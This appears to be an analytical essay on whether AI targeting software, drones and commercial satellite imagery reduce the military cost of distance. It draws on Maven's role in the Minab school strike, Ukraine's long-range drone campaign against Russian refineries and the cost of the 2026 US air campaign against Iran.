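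Other comparisons come from the vendor's customers, who also have reasons to praise the system. Cooper said that the first day was nearly twice the scale of the opening of the Iraq War in 2003, but more and better weapons could explain that as easily as software. An assessment of army exercises in 2023–24, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in 2003. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led the system's development in the same army corps, made a more modest claim, which Hvylya relays from *The Economist*, that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people. The ratios of one in a hundred and one in ten may both be right, since a targeting cell is only part of a planning staff, but the first compares an exercise with a war.

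Iraq and Iran are about equally far from the United States, so none of these comparisons shows whether AI helps more at long range than close to home.

### Speed and errors

The figures the Pentagon released after the air campaign measure how much Maven was used, not how often it was wrong. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and that daily traffic peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed.

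Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has improved a great deal since then, so these rates are out of date, but the drop in snow is still instructive because image recognition works worst where the scene differs from its training examples. A military is likely to have fewer examples from places it has rarely watched, so a model can have an information gradient of its own, with more errors in those places.

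Small differences in error rates matter because real targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 20 missile launchers and 10,000 ordinary lorries, and the software finds 90 per cent of the launchers. If it also mistakes 0.1 per cent of the lorries for launchers, its list of targets has 18 real ones and 10 false ones. If it mistakes 1 per cent in a less familiar country, the list has 18 real targets and 100 false ones. Analysts then have to sort them, which takes time the software was supposed to save.

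A longer list also multiplies mistakes that were already in the records:

wrong strikes per day = n × e × (1 − c)

If a military strikes 100 targets a day, 2 per cent of its target records are wrong and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors, it hits one wrong target every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it hits two every day. If the rush also means that reviewers catch only half the errors, it hits ten. The share of wrong records would then have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent to get back to one wrong target every five days.

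Whether reviewers keep up depends partly on how much time they have. Vision of Humanity reports that the army exercises set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. Researchers have seen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, at very short distances. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in neighboring Gaza, told journalists that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

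CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines checking each other will make fewer mistakes than either alone. That is plausible when the checking happens, but by several accounts much of it did not happen on the first day of the war with Iran.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children.

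The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and American databases still listed it as military. Builders appear to have finished walling it off, with separate entrances, by 2017, according to a Bloomberg investigation recounted by Torpey. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Within days of the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used commercial images to suggest that the targeting information was out of date.

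An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to The Decoder, recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) complained in a letter to the Pentagon that the military kept revalidating the school as a target for years afterwards.

Accounts differ on what warnings planners had. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about stale intelligence for "expediency", as Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Bloomberg's sources said that some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it was unclear why they thought it would. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the database but Maven didn't display them.

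As Klare notes, officials first blamed human error, telling *The New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Baker, in *Kill Chain* (2026), objected that the public debate had ignored Maven, the system that ran the targeting, and focused on whether the chatbot Claude had picked the school. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that planners had fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. They listed overreliance on Maven among the failures, along with bad intelligence and old imagery. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

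Maven reportedly recommended the site, but nobody has publicly established that the recommendation caused the strike. The record was wrong long before Maven processed it, and planners working from a paper list might have attacked the same building. Proving a causal link would take evidence that Maven ranked the school higher than people would have, or that someone would have checked the record if the software hadn't made the list look finished. The second possibility fits officials' accounts. The pace of the first day left less time for confirmation, and the command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from any such team reviewed the site before launch.

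The Pentagon's own findings might settle the matter. In April, the investigating officer reportedly submitted them to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold them until at least after the elections of 3 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because the country had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

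Most of these failures had little to do with distance. Unconnected databases, ignored warnings and staff cuts could lead a military to hit the wrong building 100 km from its own border. But distance, or at least lack of access, mattered because the people who knew the building was a school had no way to correct an American record, whereas a planner could have telephoned someone in a town at home.

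But the correction was also online, where it was as easy to read from Florida as from Tehran. AI could do most to flatten the information gradient by comparing every target record with local websites, maps and recent images. This would help most in places where a military has no one to ask. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some.

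Such checks would still need some understanding of the society. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a former Iranian teacher who says that more than 30 schools share the Minab school's name and serve families close to the Revolutionary Guard. A program looking for links between the building and the Guard would have found real ones, even though the children were civilians.

### The drone strike in Kabul

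In Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, analysts misread current drone footage. Drones followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because the military expected the Islamic State to attack in a similar car. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Analysts watched him and others load containers of water and mistook the containers for explosives. A missile then killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

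The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Once the analysts suspected the car, each ordinary stop looked like part of a plot, so eight hours of video gave them more to misread. At Minab, by contrast, one recent photograph might have saved the school.

Better object recognition would probably not have helped Ahmadi. Software could have labelled the car, the men and the containers correctly without establishing who the men were or what they were doing. His employer could have quickly explained both. American troops were at the airport only a few kilometres away, but the Afghan government had collapsed, and most of the people the United States would normally have asked were gone. The analysts lacked access to people, which a drone can't provide however long it stays overhead.

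A language model might have helped by matching the car's stops with the address of the aid organization's office, or it might have made things worse by writing a fluent summary of the case for suspicion. Torpey describes a later episode in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely identified a Chinese-flagged ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. An analyst who knows a place well is more likely to catch such an error, so a chatbot whose answers can't be checked could steepen the information gradient.

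### Satellite images for everyone

Wohlstetter thought that only the largest powers could afford to gather intelligence worldwide. Commercial satellites have since made much of this intelligence available to anyone, and AI now does some of the interpretation. Before the United States attacked Iran, the Shanghai company MizarVision published free satellite images of American forces in the Middle East, with AI-generated labels. The images showed F-22 fighters in Israel, radar aircraft in Saudi Arabia and missile-defence batteries in Jordan, according to the Washington Examiner. Iran later hit several of the sites MizarVision had shown. In the first days of the war, Iran destroyed a $500 million missile-defence radar in Jordan.

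The sequence doesn't prove that Iran used those pictures, because it had watched the American bases for years and had other sources. Whatever it relied on, its strikes were accurate. Small Wars Journal's *The American Military Base* (2026) summarizes a *Washington Post* review that found damage to at least 228 structures or systems at 15 American sites, with few signs of random impacts. Iran also published its own satellite pictures despite wartime restrictions on commercial imagery.

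Buying or downloading satellite images greatly flattens the information gradient for a state with no satellites of its own. A commercial satellite photographs Guam as easily as Jordan, so a state that could once observe only its neighbours can now study a base on another continent. Iran's success is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the bases it hit were close by.

Large military bases are also unusually easy to interpret, because they stay in one place and follow familiar layouts, and a parked radar aircraft has a distinctive shape. Moving targets are much harder to track. A ship that makes 25 knots can be anywhere within 278 km of its last known position after six hours, an area of about 240,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of the United Kingdom. A buyer who gets one image a day can therefore find an airfield but will usually lose track of a fleet.

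With image-recognition software of the same quality, a defender would learn more about an attacking force than that force would learn about the defender. An American force operating far from home depends on bases, fuel depots and radars that anyone can photograph and label. Its opponent can hide launchers, as Biddle and Oelrich pointed out, and put headquarters in ordinary buildings, which are hard to identify without local knowledge.

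## Long-range drone strikes in the Russia–Ukraine war

An oil refinery is as easy to find in a satellite image as an air base, and it can't move. Ukraine has attacked Russian refineries and factories at ever greater distances since 2022. A test of whether the gradient has flattened would compare strikes on similar targets in one country at 1,000 km and at 2,000 km or more, and Ukraine's campaign comes closer than any other to allowing that comparison. The figures come mostly from the two governments and from a company that sells the drones.

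### How reach grew from 2022 to 2026

Russia needed little extra range because the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which it first used in September 2022 and now builds as the Geran-2, could already reach all of Ukraine. The drone carried about 50 kg of explosive, and some later versions carry 90 kg. Outside estimates put its price at about $20,000 to $70,000. The number of launches grew, and in one night in September 2025 Russia launched 810 drones and decoys. Ukraine reported stopping 747 of them, or 92 per cent.

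Ukraine had much further to go, and started with leftovers:

| Date | Target | Distance from Ukraine, km | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Engels air base | about 600 | Converted Soviet reconnaissance drone |
| April 2024 | Drone factory site at Yelabuga | about 1,200 | Converted light aircraft |
| October 2025 | Refinery at Tyumen | about 2,000 | Long-range attack drone |
| July 2026 | Refinery at Omsk | over 2,500 | New long-range drone |
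| September 2026 | Gas plants in the Yamalo-Nenets region | about 2,700 | FP-1 attack drone |

Reports of the two longest strikes give different distances because some measure from Ukraine's border and others measure the drones' flight path. *Ukrainian Drones Hit Omsk Oil Refinery For The First Time* (RFE/RL, 2026) puts Omsk more than 2,500 km from the border, while *Ukraine's New Drones Hit Russia's Largest Oil Refinery* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that the drones flew 3,000 km to reach it. For the September strike, *Ukraine Carried Out Its Deepest Drone Strike On Russia Ever* (Altman, 2026) gives 1,700 miles (about 2,700 km) from the border, and *Ukraine says drones hit Russia's gas heartland* (Thomas, 2026) gives a flight of more than 3,000 km. If the drones sent to Omsk were avoiding air defences, those defences lengthened the route by about 20 per cent.

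The number of strikes grew even faster than their range. Fire Point, which makes the FP-1, counted more than 920 successful deep strikes in 2026 by late November, or about one every eight hours, according to Шподарева's *Кожні вісім годин — нове ураження* (2026). 24 Канал's *Від десятків до тисячі* (2026) puts the company's 2026 figure at about 90 times its 2022 figure. *The New York Times* independently counted 40 oil and defence-industry sites hit in 50 days, according to 24 Канал's *Далекобійні удари України охопили майже 2,5 тисячі кілометрів і щонайменше 5 морів* (2026), whereas Fire Point's rate would give about 150 strikes in that time. Both could be right if Ukraine struck many sites repeatedly and also attacked other kinds of target, but Fire Point has an obvious interest in defining success generously.

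*Долетают 5-9%* (Ханас, 2026) reports an Associated Press finding from August that Ukraine had tripled its deep strikes but that only 5–9 per cent of the drones were getting through. Russia's own claims are broadly consistent with this. It said it had shot down 1,336 drones on 16 November and 1,441 the next day, according to h.ua's *Україна вразила 40 російських об'єктів за 50 днів далеких ударів* (2026). At $55,000 each, the price reporters gave for an FP-1 in 2025, the second day's losses would have cost Ukraine $79 million. Unless Russia exaggerated, many of those drones were therefore probably decoys or cheaper short-range models.

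### Explosive delivered and cost per hit

The cost of getting a kilogram of explosive to the target is

cost per kg = price of drone / (share arriving × kg of explosive carried)

For distances near 100 km, the best candidate is the Vyriy 15, a drone in the $500 class with AI terminal guidance. It reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away, about six times the range of earlier drones of its kind, according to Amir (2026), in *Cheaper than an iPhone*. For longer distances there is the FP-1, which in 2025 had a reported range of 1,600 km with a 60 kg warhead. Several of the other inputs are guesses:

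| | 100 km | 1,000 km | 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Vyriy 15 | FP-1 | FP-1 with extra fuel |
| Price | $500 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Explosive carried, kg | 2 (assumed) | 60 | 30 (assumed) |
| Share arriving | 10% (assumed) | 5–9% | 5–9% (assumed unchanged) |
| Cost per arrival | $5,000 | $0.6–1.1 million | $0.6–1.1 million |
| Cost per kg delivered | $2,500 | $10,000–18,000 | $20,000–37,000 |

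The steep rise between 100 and 1,000 km is weak evidence about the gradient because it compares two different aircraft. A small drone can burn out a fuel lorry but would do little damage to a refinery. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 km is better evidence. The airframe costs about the same and the extra fuel is cheap, so the cost of distance comes from the smaller warhead and any extra losses on the way.

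The 5–9 per cent figure averages over all distances, so it doesn't show how many more drones are lost on longer flights. If 8 per cent of drones arrived at 1,000 km and only 4 per cent at 2,000 km, the cost per kilogram would quadruple between the two instead of doubling. Losses may not climb that quickly. On that night in September 2025, about 8 per cent of Russia's drones got past Ukraine's defences after flights of mostly a few hundred kilometres, and Ukraine's drones do roughly as well on much longer flights. But this is weak evidence, because the two countries' defences and decoys differ.

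Drone losses could plausibly level off over Russia, because air defences cluster near the front and around valuable sites, and doubling a drone's range roughly quadruples the area the defender has to watch. Political Wire's *Ukraine’s Deep Strikes Grow in Scale and Scope* (2026) quotes *The New York Times* as saying that Ukraine has turned Russia's size into a liability. Радіо Свобода's *Дістали «недосяжного гіганта»* reports that nearly all of Russia's important refining was within range after the Omsk strike. Strategists have usually counted a large territory as protection, and it still protects against an invading army.

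### What AI contributes

AI could do most to flatten the gradient by helping drones navigate without satellites. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the errors add up. A drone that drifts by 1 per cent of the distance it has flown is 1 km off course after 100 km and 20 km off after 2,000 km. Software that compares the camera's view with a stored map can correct the position at every recognisable river bend or road junction. With a correction every 50 km, the error stays within about 500 metres however far the drone flies.

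**Terminal guidance** steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that Ukraine has developed drones that lock onto a chosen target in the final phase of flight, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Near the front, drones can also avoid jamming without AI. CSIS mentions drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but reached only about 10 km.

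Russia uses another method, a chain of relays described in Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026). The relays let operators steer Geran drones up to 150–175 km from the last ground station, about twice as far as in 2025. The video is delayed, but this hardly matters when the target is a railway yard or a fuel depot. The network depends on radio towers near the front and along the Belarusian border, so it works much like a forward base.

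Drones flying beyond the range of such relays have fewer alternatives to AI. The Ukrainian aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap argues in 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів* (2026) that all of Ukraine's long-range drones now carry AI, since Starlink doesn't work over Russia and a pilot could hardly steer them at the end of the flight. This is an inference, and it overlooks satellite navigation. A refinery is hundreds of metres across, so a drone with a jam-resistant satellite receiver could hit it without having to recognise it. AI is more likely to matter when the target is a single distillation column a few metres wide.

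If Kryvolap is broadly right, AI flattens the gradient, since a drone flying only 10 km could use a cable instead. AI also helps considerably at middle distances. A drone flying at an altitude of 100 metres drops below a ground station's horizon at about 41 km, so the Vyriy 15 would have needed relays or its own guidance to finish a 110 km flight.

Onboard models are short of power as well as memory. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that a small drone could carry a data-centre chip and a spare battery, which together weigh about 1.5 kg, but could power the chip for only about ten seconds. Opponents also adapt. CSIS quotes Nick Reynolds of RUSI, the British defence institute, on a "six week learning cycle on the battlefield".

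Russia's measures against image recognition have included paint and old tyres. At Savasleyka, an air base about 420 miles from the border, satellite images showed fake MiG-31s painted on the tarmac and real ones with tyres piled on their wings. Ukraine nevertheless says it hit five aircraft there in November 2026, and Russian war bloggers mocked the tyres, according to *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026). Ukraine didn't name the weapon, and the bloggers guessed at Neptune missiles or jet-powered drones, so the strike can't yet be credited to AI.

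**Route planning** is harder to attribute to AI. Software can search thousands of paths around radars and bad weather, but the radars have to be located first. CSIS reports that Ukraine's defence ministry uses AI on satellite images, drone footage and reports from the ground to list potential targets. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence was also helping Ukraine plan the routes, altitude and timing of its strikes on Russian energy sites.

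US support for the campaign has since weakened. President Trump called for an end to the refinery strikes, and Associated Press' *Ukraine resumes attacks on Russian oil refineries* (2026) describes relations as teetering when Ukraine resumed them in October. If the United States withheld its intelligence and the share of drones arriving did not fall, that would be good evidence that Ukraine's own software and sources had replaced US intelligence.

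### What engines and factories contribute

Better guidance can't explain most of the growth in strikes. Even if the share of drones arriving had risen from 1 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2026 entirely because of AI, that would account for only a ninefold increase. Fire Point's figures show a ninetyfold increase, so the remaining factor of ten has to come from launching more drones.

Cheap parts and large factories made that possible. Davis estimates that a satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of what it did in 1980. By Davis's count, one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month and the country can afford four million a year, though nearly all of these are small models for use near the front. Building more long-range drones raises the number of arrivals by the same percentage at every distance, so it doesn't flatten the gradient by itself.

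A drone's range depends mainly on its airframe. In July 2026, President Zelensky said the reach of Ukraine's drones would grow from 3,000 to 4,000 km that year and to as much as 10,000 km in 2027 (Savić, 2026, *Ukraine’s Drones Will Hit 2,485 Miles This Year*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Zelensky confirms Ukraine's drones will reach 6,000 miles in 2027* that the 2027 range could put San Francisco within reach. No target in Russia requires a range of 10,000 km, and even Vladivostok is only about 7,000 km from Kyiv.

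As the range equation implies, Ukraine would need a far more efficient aircraft to carry a useful warhead about 10,000 km. At 180 km/h the flight would last about 55 hours. Without satellite navigation, a drone that drifted by 1 per cent of the distance flown would end up 100 km from its target. Visual navigation is therefore close to essential, but it wouldn't work over an ocean, where there are no river bends or road junctions to recognise.

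### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at four air bases. Two of the bases, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo, are about 500–700 km from Ukraine, within reach of its long-range drones at the time. Belaya, in Siberia, is about 4,300 km away and was far beyond their range. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled small quadcopters into Russia, hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins and put the cabins on lorries. The drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew the last few kilometres.

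The SBU said that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which around 10 were destroyed. Even on the American count, and assuming one drone per aircraft, 17 per cent of the drones hit an aircraft. That is about twice the best rate for drones flown from Ukraine, and the targets were worth far more. A fifth attack, on a base in the Russian Far East, failed when the lorry carrying the drones caught fire before they could launch.

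AI had a supporting role, since a pilot with a good phone signal could have hit the target without it. Operators in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. According to the SBU, drones that lost the signal switched to AI, which followed a planned route to the aircraft. The service had reportedly trained the software on the same types of Soviet bomber in a Ukrainian museum. The number of drones that needed this backup is not public, so it is unclear how many hits depended on it.

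Preparation took about 18 months. If each drone cost $1,000, all 117 together cost less than three FP-1s, but the main burden was the time agents spent renting premises, assembling cargo and staying hidden in Russia. Ukraine therefore overcame the distance before the attack, by pre-positioning the drones.

Ukraine had to get people and parts across the border and build a cover however far away the target was. After that, another 1,000 km of Russian road cost only some diesel and a driver's wages, so a base in Siberia was not much harder to attack than one near Moscow. The operation seems to have combined a large initial effort with a nearly flat gradient. That effort was good for only one attack, however. Russia started searching lorries afterwards, and Ukraine would have had to build a new network to try again, whereas Fire Point's drones can fly the same route the next night. Israel's launches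 from inside Iran in the same month had the same limitation.

Some long-range strikes may combine the two methods. *Ukraine and Russian Resistance Strike One of Russia’s Largest Oil Refineries*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Russian resistance forces helped with an FP-1 drone attack on the refinery at Nizhnekamsk, more than 1,000 km from the front. If people on the ground supplied target information, the strike required more than a drone that could fly that far.

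### Effects on refining and on the front

Ukraine claimed in October 2026 to have taken out more than half of Russia's refining capacity, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine claims its attacks have taken out more than half* (2026). According to International Energy Agency figures reported by 24 Канал, Russia refined about 30 per cent less oil than the year before, and produced 20 per cent less petrol and nearly 30 per cent less diesel.

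These numbers are closer than they look. If refineries were using 75 of every 100 units of capacity a year earlier, a 30 per cent fall would leave them using about 52. Nearly half of the capacity would be idle, but some of it was idle before the drone strikes began. The year-on-year comparison also leaves out damage from 2025, when Ukraine was already striking refineries heavily.

The strikes have done enough damage for the Russian public to notice. Brest and Nerozzi (2026) report in *Ukraine missile and drone blitz heaps pressure and pain on Putin* that by July Vladimir Putin had acknowledged queues at petrol stations. Russia has also restricted fuel exports. Ukraine has to keep striking refineries because Russia keeps repairing them. Russia can still sell some of the crude it can't refine, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Hits Russian Refineries Nine Times in 13 Days*, which describes the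 cost of the repairs, also notes that oil above $100 a barrel has brought Moscow a windfall.

There is less evidence that the strikes have affected the fighting. Russia normally makes about twice as much diesel as it uses, so it can lose 30 per cent of output and cut exports before its army runs short. The army also gets fuel before civilians do. Destroying a fuel lorry 110 km behind the front may affect a brigade within days, while a refinery fire in Omsk affects the same brigade only through the national fuel market, if at all. The military value of a hit therefore falls with distance even when the drone arrives intact.

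The strikes may help Ukraine at the front in other ways. According to 24 Канал, *The New York Times* judged that they had forced Russia to move air defences away from the front. *Ukraine is hitting Russian oil, petrochemicals, and strike bases* (Katola, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Ukraine is probably hitting air bases and industry partly to make up for a shortage of interceptors. Destroying a bomber on the ground saves the missiles that Ukraine would otherwise fire at its bombs.

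The campaign had not forced Russia to stop fighting by early December 2026. *Locals report smoke near a Russian aircraft plant* (Zoria, 2026) describes another Ukrainian attack on Nizhnekamsk on the night of 3 December. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, has conceded that deep strikes can't win the war alone, though each one leaves Russia with repairs to make and lost production. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, has questioned their effectiveness. The British defence minister, Wes Streeting, replied that they gain time and save lives. These positions are compatible, since a campaign can weaken an enemy for years without making it give in.

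### Why a war between neighbours is limited evidence

A state with a modest economy can hit a large fixed target more than 2,500 km away with a propeller drone. This matters well beyond the current war, because Omsk is about as far from Ukraine as Taiwan is from Guam. Ukraine, however, launches from its own soil, beside its own factories, and its drones enter enemy airspace as soon as they cross the border. It therefore needs no overseas bases, tankers or permission to fly over a third country. Most states that wanted to coerce a distant country would have to arrange all of these before launching.

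The information and interest gradients are also close to flat in this war. Ukrainians and Russians worked in the same Soviet oil and aircraft industries, many Ukrainians speak Russian, and the SBU could practise on a Soviet bomber in a local museum. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so its government can lose more than 90 per cent of its drones every night and keep attacking. A government coercing a country on another continent over a smaller stake might well stop at that loss rate, however good its software.

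Ukraine's attacks at sea are better evidence about projecting power over long distances. 24 Канал reported that seven sea drones attacked Russian ships near Benghazi, Libya, in November 2026 and sank the corvette *Mercury*. Drones launched from Ukraine's coast would have had to pass through the Turkish straits and cross much of the Mediterranean, so these much more likely started from a ship or shore nearby. That would make the attack another case of pre-positioning.

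## The air campaigns against Iran in 2025 and 2026

Washington is about 10,000 km from Tehran, so the two American campaigns against Iran fit the problem Boulding described much better than Ukraine's. In the second, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used AI on a large scale, chiefly the Maven targeting software. But most of their aircraft took off from ships or bases near Iran, so the difficulty of distance lay mainly in reaching those positions, defending them and keeping permission to use them.

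### The June 2025 strikes

In June 2025 seven B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iran's nuclear sites. Breaking Defense reports that the outward flight took 18 hours and that the operation used about 75 guided weapons and more than 125 aircraft, including dozens of tankers. The crews flew more than 13,000 miles (about 21,000 km) in 36 hours without landing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site*. TWZ's *B-2 Strikes On Iran* reports that the bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine in the region fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan.

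The bombers alone flew 252 hours to drop 14 bombs, or 18 hours per bomb. Diego Garcia is about 5,200 km from Fordow, so a mission from there would have taken roughly half as long. The extra hours hardly matter in a single raid, but they would in a long campaign. If all 19 American B-2s carried 16 smaller guided bombs each and flew from Missouri every third day, they could hit about 100 targets a day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign.

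The raid also depended on information that had taken a long time to gather. The Air Force says the strike was 15 years in the making and credits both the crews and specialists at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that studies how to destroy such sites.

Israel, which had started the war nine days earlier, dealt with distance differently. In the war's first hours, its operatives launched drones from inside Iran, reportedly at air defences and missile launchers. The drones were pre-positioned, as in Ukraine's attack on the Russian bomber bases, but they also supported a longer campaign, because each air-defence battery they disabled made it safer for Israeli jets to fly the roughly 1,600 km to Tehran and bomb from overhead.

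### What the 2026 war cost

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of the 2026 war, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, is CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* It puts the extra cost to the Department of Defense at about $40 billion, within a range of $34–42 billion, in six categories:

| Category | Cost, $ billion | Connection with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moving forces to the region and back | 0.17 | Direct |
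| Munitions | 26.1 | Missiles fired from long range, and interceptors to protect forward bases |
| Higher operational tempo | 0.75 | Longer deployments and more flying |
| Lost and damaged equipment | 1.8–3.5 | Partly aircraft parked at forward bases |
| Damage to bases | 4.0–9.4 | Forward bases within Iran's reach |
| Fuel prices, security and overtime | 1.5 | Very little; mostly dearer oil for the whole department |

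Moving the forces accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the total cost, which fits Wohlstetter's claim that crossing an ocean is cheap. But CSIS counts only what the war added to the existing budget. The Pentagon was already paying for the aircraft carriers, transport aircraft and their crews, so most of the cost of distance is incurred in peacetime. A state without such forces would have to buy them before it could fight a similar war.

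Distance also delayed the attack. President Trump threatened to intervene on 2 January, reports of forces moving soon followed, and the first strikes came eight weeks after the threat. Diplomacy took up some of that time, but software that cuts target selection from hours to seconds does little to speed up the assembly of two carrier groups and more than 200 fighters.

Later estimates fall on both sides of CSIS's figure. Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026) reports Central Command's October figure of $47.1 billion, up from about $37.5 billion in July. The October figure includes nearly $30 billion for munitions and $7.6 billion for combat air operations, but excludes base repairs. The amount for air operations is ten times what CSIS allows for the higher tempo, probably because Central Command counts flying that CSIS treats as already in the budget. *Iran war has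 cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a lower September estimate of about $38 billion from the Congressional Budget Office.

### The price of staying out of reach

The war was most expensive at the start. The Pentagon told Congress that the first six days had cost $11.3 billion, and CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the total at $16.5 billion by day 12. The average daily cost fell from about $1.9 billion in the first six days to about $0.9 billion in the next six. Iran was firing fewer missiles and drones by then, so the Americans needed fewer interceptors, and they had also switched to cheaper weapons.

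They had opened with stand-off weapons, which ships and aircraft launch from beyond the reach of the target's defences. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* estimates that the first phase may have used more than 160 Tomahawks against command posts and air defences, while electronic warfare aircraft probably fired missiles that home in on radar signals. By day four General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described a shift to "stand-in" strikes from directly above Iran, where even slow Reaper drones were flying in daylight.

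A Tomahawk costs $2.6 million. An ordinary bomb with a JDAM kit, which adds satellite guidance and steerable fins, costs about $100,000 and delivers the same 1,000-pound payload with similar precision. But somebody has to fly the bomb to the target, so the full comparison is

cost per target = b + (f + p × a) / n

where b is the price of the bomb, f the cost of the flight, p the chance of losing the aircraft, a its price and n the number of bombs it drops. CSIS puts a new F-15EX fighter at $103 million. Suppose it carries two bombs and the flight costs $250,000. If no aircraft are lost, each target costs $225,000. With one loss in every 100 flights it costs $740,000, and with one in 20 it costs $2.8 million, slightly more than a Tomahawk.

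Missiles and cheap bombs cost the same to use at a loss rate of about 4.6 per cent, but a government that values its pilots' lives will prefer missiles even at much lower rates. Destroying Iran's air defences reduced the loss rate enough to justify using the cheap bombs. The Congressional Research Service counted 42 American aircraft lost or damaged, most of them drones. Assuming two bombs per flight, the rate would have been under 1 per cent even if all 42 had been on bombing flights.

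American forces used 13,629 strike munitions before the ceasefire. These included over 1,000 Tomahawks and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), more than 1,100 air-launched missiles called JASSMs. Both types cost $2.6 million per missile, and together the missiles fired cost about $5.2 billion more than the same number of guided bombs. The other munitions, more than four-fifths of the total, were mostly cheaper and shorter-ranged. Using Tomahawks for every strike would have cost $35 billion and required far more of them than the United States had.

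Most of this premium comes from air defences rather than distance. A Tomahawk fired at a well-defended neighbour would cost just as much. Once the defences were gone, B-1 and B-52 bombers started flying to Iran from the continental United States. Suppose such a mission costs $4 million, including tankers, and the bomber drops 20 guided bombs. Each target then costs $300,000, a third more than with a fighter based nearby. Intact defences, by contrast, had made each target more than ten times as expensive. Distance would still reduce the number of strikes, because a bomber that could fly every day from a base near Iran might fly only once every three days from the United States.

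AI could have saved money by shortening the expensive early phase. If Maven helped planners find and strike Iran's air defences one day sooner, it may have saved around $1 billion, the difference between the early and later daily costs. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and Israel had already destroyed many of those defences in 2025. The saving would have been about as large in a war against a neighbouring country, so it would show AI helping to overcome access denial rather than flattening the loss-of-strength gradient.

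### LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed

The United States also tried a cheaper way of staying out of reach, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136. It was first used in combat in this war, launched from at least one small warship inside the Persian Gulf. Much of southern Iran is only a few hundred kilometres from there, so the drone's first use is evidence about forward basing more than about range.

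LUCAS's cost-effectiveness depends on how many drones reach their targets. Boot, a military historian at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the price of a common Shahed at about $35,000 in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*. If LUCAS costs the same and carries the Shahed's original 50 kg of explosive, each kilogram delivered costs $700 when every drone gets through, compared with about $5,700 for a Tomahawk. LUCAS is therefore cheaper per kilogram as long as more than about one in eight arrives. With a lighter warhead, it would need a higher arrival rate. At the 5–9 per cent that Ukraine's deep strikes reportedly achieve, the Tomahawk would be cheaper. Iran's damaged defences were probably much easier to get past than Russia's, but guided bombs are also cheap to use against such defences.

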